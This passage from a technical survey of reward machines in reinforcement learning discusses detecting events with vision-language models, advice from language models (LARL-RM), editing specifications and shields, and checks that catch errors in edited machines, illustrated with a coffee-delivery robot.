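A new machine needs new labelled recordings only when it uses a new event, such as "at the badge reader". The agent still has to train on a machine that uses only known events.

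Taking the lower value for "and" can also make the agent seem closer to its goal than it is. If the robot needs a red triangle and is standing between a red circle and a green triangle, both "red" and "triangle" look close, even if the only red triangle is across the room. *RM-VLM* reports that such overestimates sometimes produced misleading rewards.

### RM-VLM: detecting events with a vision-language model

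*RM-VLM* avoids most of the labelling by using a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether each event is true in each frame. A language model derives a list of events from all the task descriptions and then writes a machine for each task.

The experimenters used a language model to generate ten machines for each of 12 tasks and compared them with machines written by experts. Of the 120 generated machines, 114 gave the same rewards as the experts' machines for every label sequence, and the other six were malformed. When the language model received the experts' list of events, all 120 were correct. However, the experimenters trained the policies only on the experts' machines. The experiments therefore tested writing machines and detecting events separately, but not the whole process from sentence to behaviour.

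Detecting events was harder than writing the machine. In a scene with a robot arm, the model's answers to "is the window fully open?" were right 59 per cent of the time. The window was fully open in 36 per cent of frames, so always answering "no" would have been right 64 per cent of the time. To cope with such errors, the agent tracks a belief over machine states, using measured error rates for each event and facts about the scene, such as that a locked drawer can't open.

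| Robot task | Best method without a machine | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These are success rates over five runs. On three tasks, the belief compensated for the wrong labels. On the second task, which requires recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, the success rate fell by almost half even though the machine was the same and correct.

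Neither RM-VLM nor Ground-Compose-Reinforce revises its machine. In both methods, the machine and the detectors produce all the agent's rewards, so no reward can contradict the machine.

### LARL-RM: advice that experience can overrule

*Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) presents an older method, LARL-RM, that does let experience correct the language model. As in JIRP, the agent infers the machine from the rewards the environment supplies. The language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, only gives advice, by writing an automaton that accepts the label sequences that might earn a positive reward and rejects those that can't. The SAT solver then looks for the smallest machine that fits the counterexamples and never rewards a rejected sequence.

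Good advice can greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. In the earlier corridor example, JIRP needed three counterexamples to find the reward machine for the coffee task. Working through the search by hand with the advice "no reward without coffee" shows that the first delivery is enough, because the advice rules out both the one-state machine that rewards every office visit and the two-state machine that counts empty steps.

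If the agent earns a reward for a sequence that the advice rejects, LARL-RM adds that sequence to the prompt and asks for a new automaton. It then infers a new machine and resets the Q-values. LARL-RM limits the number of requests, and once they run out, the agent learns without advice. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues can therefore prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy even if the language model is always wrong.

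They tested the method on two driving tasks, with five runs each, and report that it sped up convergence by 30 per cent. When the first advice was wrong, agents that asked for new advice still learned faster than agents that had no advice. Agents that couldn't ask again sometimes learned more slowly.

LARL-RM assumes fixed rules, so a rule change could cause its safeguard to reject correct advice. Suppose coffee now has to go to the guard's desk, and the language model correctly advises that delivering it to the office no longer earns a reward. The agent still has an old trace in which {c}, {o} earned a reward of 1. Under the published algorithm, that trace counts as evidence against the new advice, so the agent would reject the advice.

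### Editing a machine while the agent runs

*Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* (Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, 2026) argues that people should be able to change an agent's behaviour by editing a readable specification instead of retraining the agent. The specification is a knowledge graph, a structured collection of facts and rules, rather than a reward machine. The position paper has no experiments, but its distinction between constraints and preferences also applies to reward machines.

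A *hard constraint* forbids certain actions in certain situations. A filter called a shield removes the forbidden actions from the policy's options, so a new constraint takes effect at the next step. A *soft preference* subtracts a cost from the reward:

r′ = r − λ × cost,

where λ sets how much the preference matters. Editing a preference changes the reward at once, but the policy may need further training before it reliably follows.

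A reward machine on its own can express a prohibition only through rewards. Suppose someone adds the event "on a wet floor" and makes it trigger a transition to "failed". A trained robot will keep crossing the wet floor until its Q-values have changed, and if it has stopped learning, it will never react. A shield would stop it immediately, but only if the robot can predict which moves lead onto the wet floor.

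The table applies this reasoning to a robot that has mastered the coffee task.

| Edit | What changes at once | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid a corridor, with a shield | The robot stops using it | Learning a good detour |
| Cut the delivery reward to 0.5 | The reward for the next delivery | Q-values, and the policy if another task now pays better |
| Prefer quiet routes at night | The reward for noisy moves | The policy |
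| Require mail as well | Coffee alone earns nothing | The policy, unless the robot already knows how to fetch mail from there |
| Require a stop at a new badge reader | Nothing useful until the robot can detect the reader | The detector, then the policy |

Khandelwal and colleagues propose measuring, after an edit, how often the agent succeeds without retraining, how often it violates a constraint, and how quickly limited retraining restores its performance.

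### Checks before an edit takes effect

A program can catch many mistakes in an edited machine before the agent uses it. Most of the checks below follow from the definition of a reward machine.

Every machine state needs exactly one transition for each label. Suppose someone adds the row "mail leads to v₂" to the state "coffee in hand" and leaves the old rows unchanged. The old rows already cover every label, so all eight labels that contain mail now have two transitions. With four events and a few machine states, a program can check every combination of state and label for such errors.

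The goal must also still be reachable. A search through the machine's transitions finds states from which no path leads to "done". The search isn't enough, because the environment may be unable to produce the labels on a path. A machine that rewards only the label {c, o} passes the search, but no robot can complete the task if the coffee machine and the office are in different cells. A new shield can cause the same problem by blocking the only corridor.

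The person making the edit can also write test traces, as programmers write tests for software. For the mail requirement, {c}, {m}, {o} should produce rewards of 0, 0, 1, and {c}, {o} should produce 0, 0. The search for equivalent states described earlier can supply another test by finding a label sequence for which the old and new machines give different rewards. The person can then decide whether that difference was intended.

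When a reward machine gives intermediate rewards, an agent may be able to collect them repeatedly by going around a loop. To prevent this, Creus Castanyer and colleagues require that no loop in the machine has a positive total reward, and that the final reward is larger than any total the agent can collect without finishing. One of their machines gives 0.1 for picking up a key and subtracts 0.1 for dropping it. A reward machine for coffee delivery might instead give 0.1 for each pickup, with no penalty for putting the coffee down. With γ = 0.9, a robot nine or more steps from the office would then earn more by picking up and putting down its coffee forever than by delivering it.

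They argue that their two conditions preserve the best policy, but with discounting this isn't always true. If a pickup earns 0.97 and a delivery earns 1 in the earlier map with two coffee machines, both conditions hold, but the slow route through the nearer coffee machine now has a higher return (1.068) than the route that delivers soonest (1.067). Smaller bonuses make such reversals less likely, and potential-based shaping rules them out.

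Editing a machine in the middle of an episode also requires choosing which state the new machine starts in. Suppose the robot is carrying coffee when the mail requirement is added. If the new machine starts in "no coffee", the robot has to fetch coffee again. Running the episode's labels so far through the new machine puts it in "coffee, no mail", which is correct. The same method works for a new formula. But if the robot crossed a wet floor before anyone prohibited it, replaying the labels would put the new machine in "failed". If the edit isn't urgent, the simplest solution is to wait until the next episode to apply it.

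### How much a readable machine helps

A readable machine is most useful for catching misread instructions. "Bring coffee and mail to the office" could mean one trip with both items or two separate trips. Each reading gives a different machine, so a person can see which one the language model used. A reader can find an error like the missing transition for a dropped key in ARM-FM when the machine is small, but this is much harder when it has a thousand states.

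Reading the machine doesn't reveal a faulty detector. If the coffee detector also fires at the tea machine, the transition still reads "coffee leads to coffee in hand". Khandelwal and colleagues treat this mismatch between symbols and the world as a central risk, because a correct edit may then have no effect or the wrong one. RM-VLM supports their view, since it had trouble with closing and locking even though its machine was correct.

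A reward function that nobody can read also depends on perception, so detector errors are not a reason to prefer one to a reward machine. In the Ground-Compose-Reinforce experiments, Li and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the rewards directly from the same recordings. On the robot tasks, agents earned high rewards from this network but achieved little or nothing. A reward machine at least divides the problem into a few events that people can test one at a time, which is how the RM-VLM experimenters found the weak window detector.

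Such tests require some correct labels, and so does catching errors after deployment. If the machine and its detectors are the only source of reward, a robot that mistakes tea for coffee and delivers it gets exactly the rewards its machine predicts. The robot needs an outside signal, such as a button that the person in the office presses when the coffee arrives. A missing press would be a counterexample, and the robot could start looking for the error.
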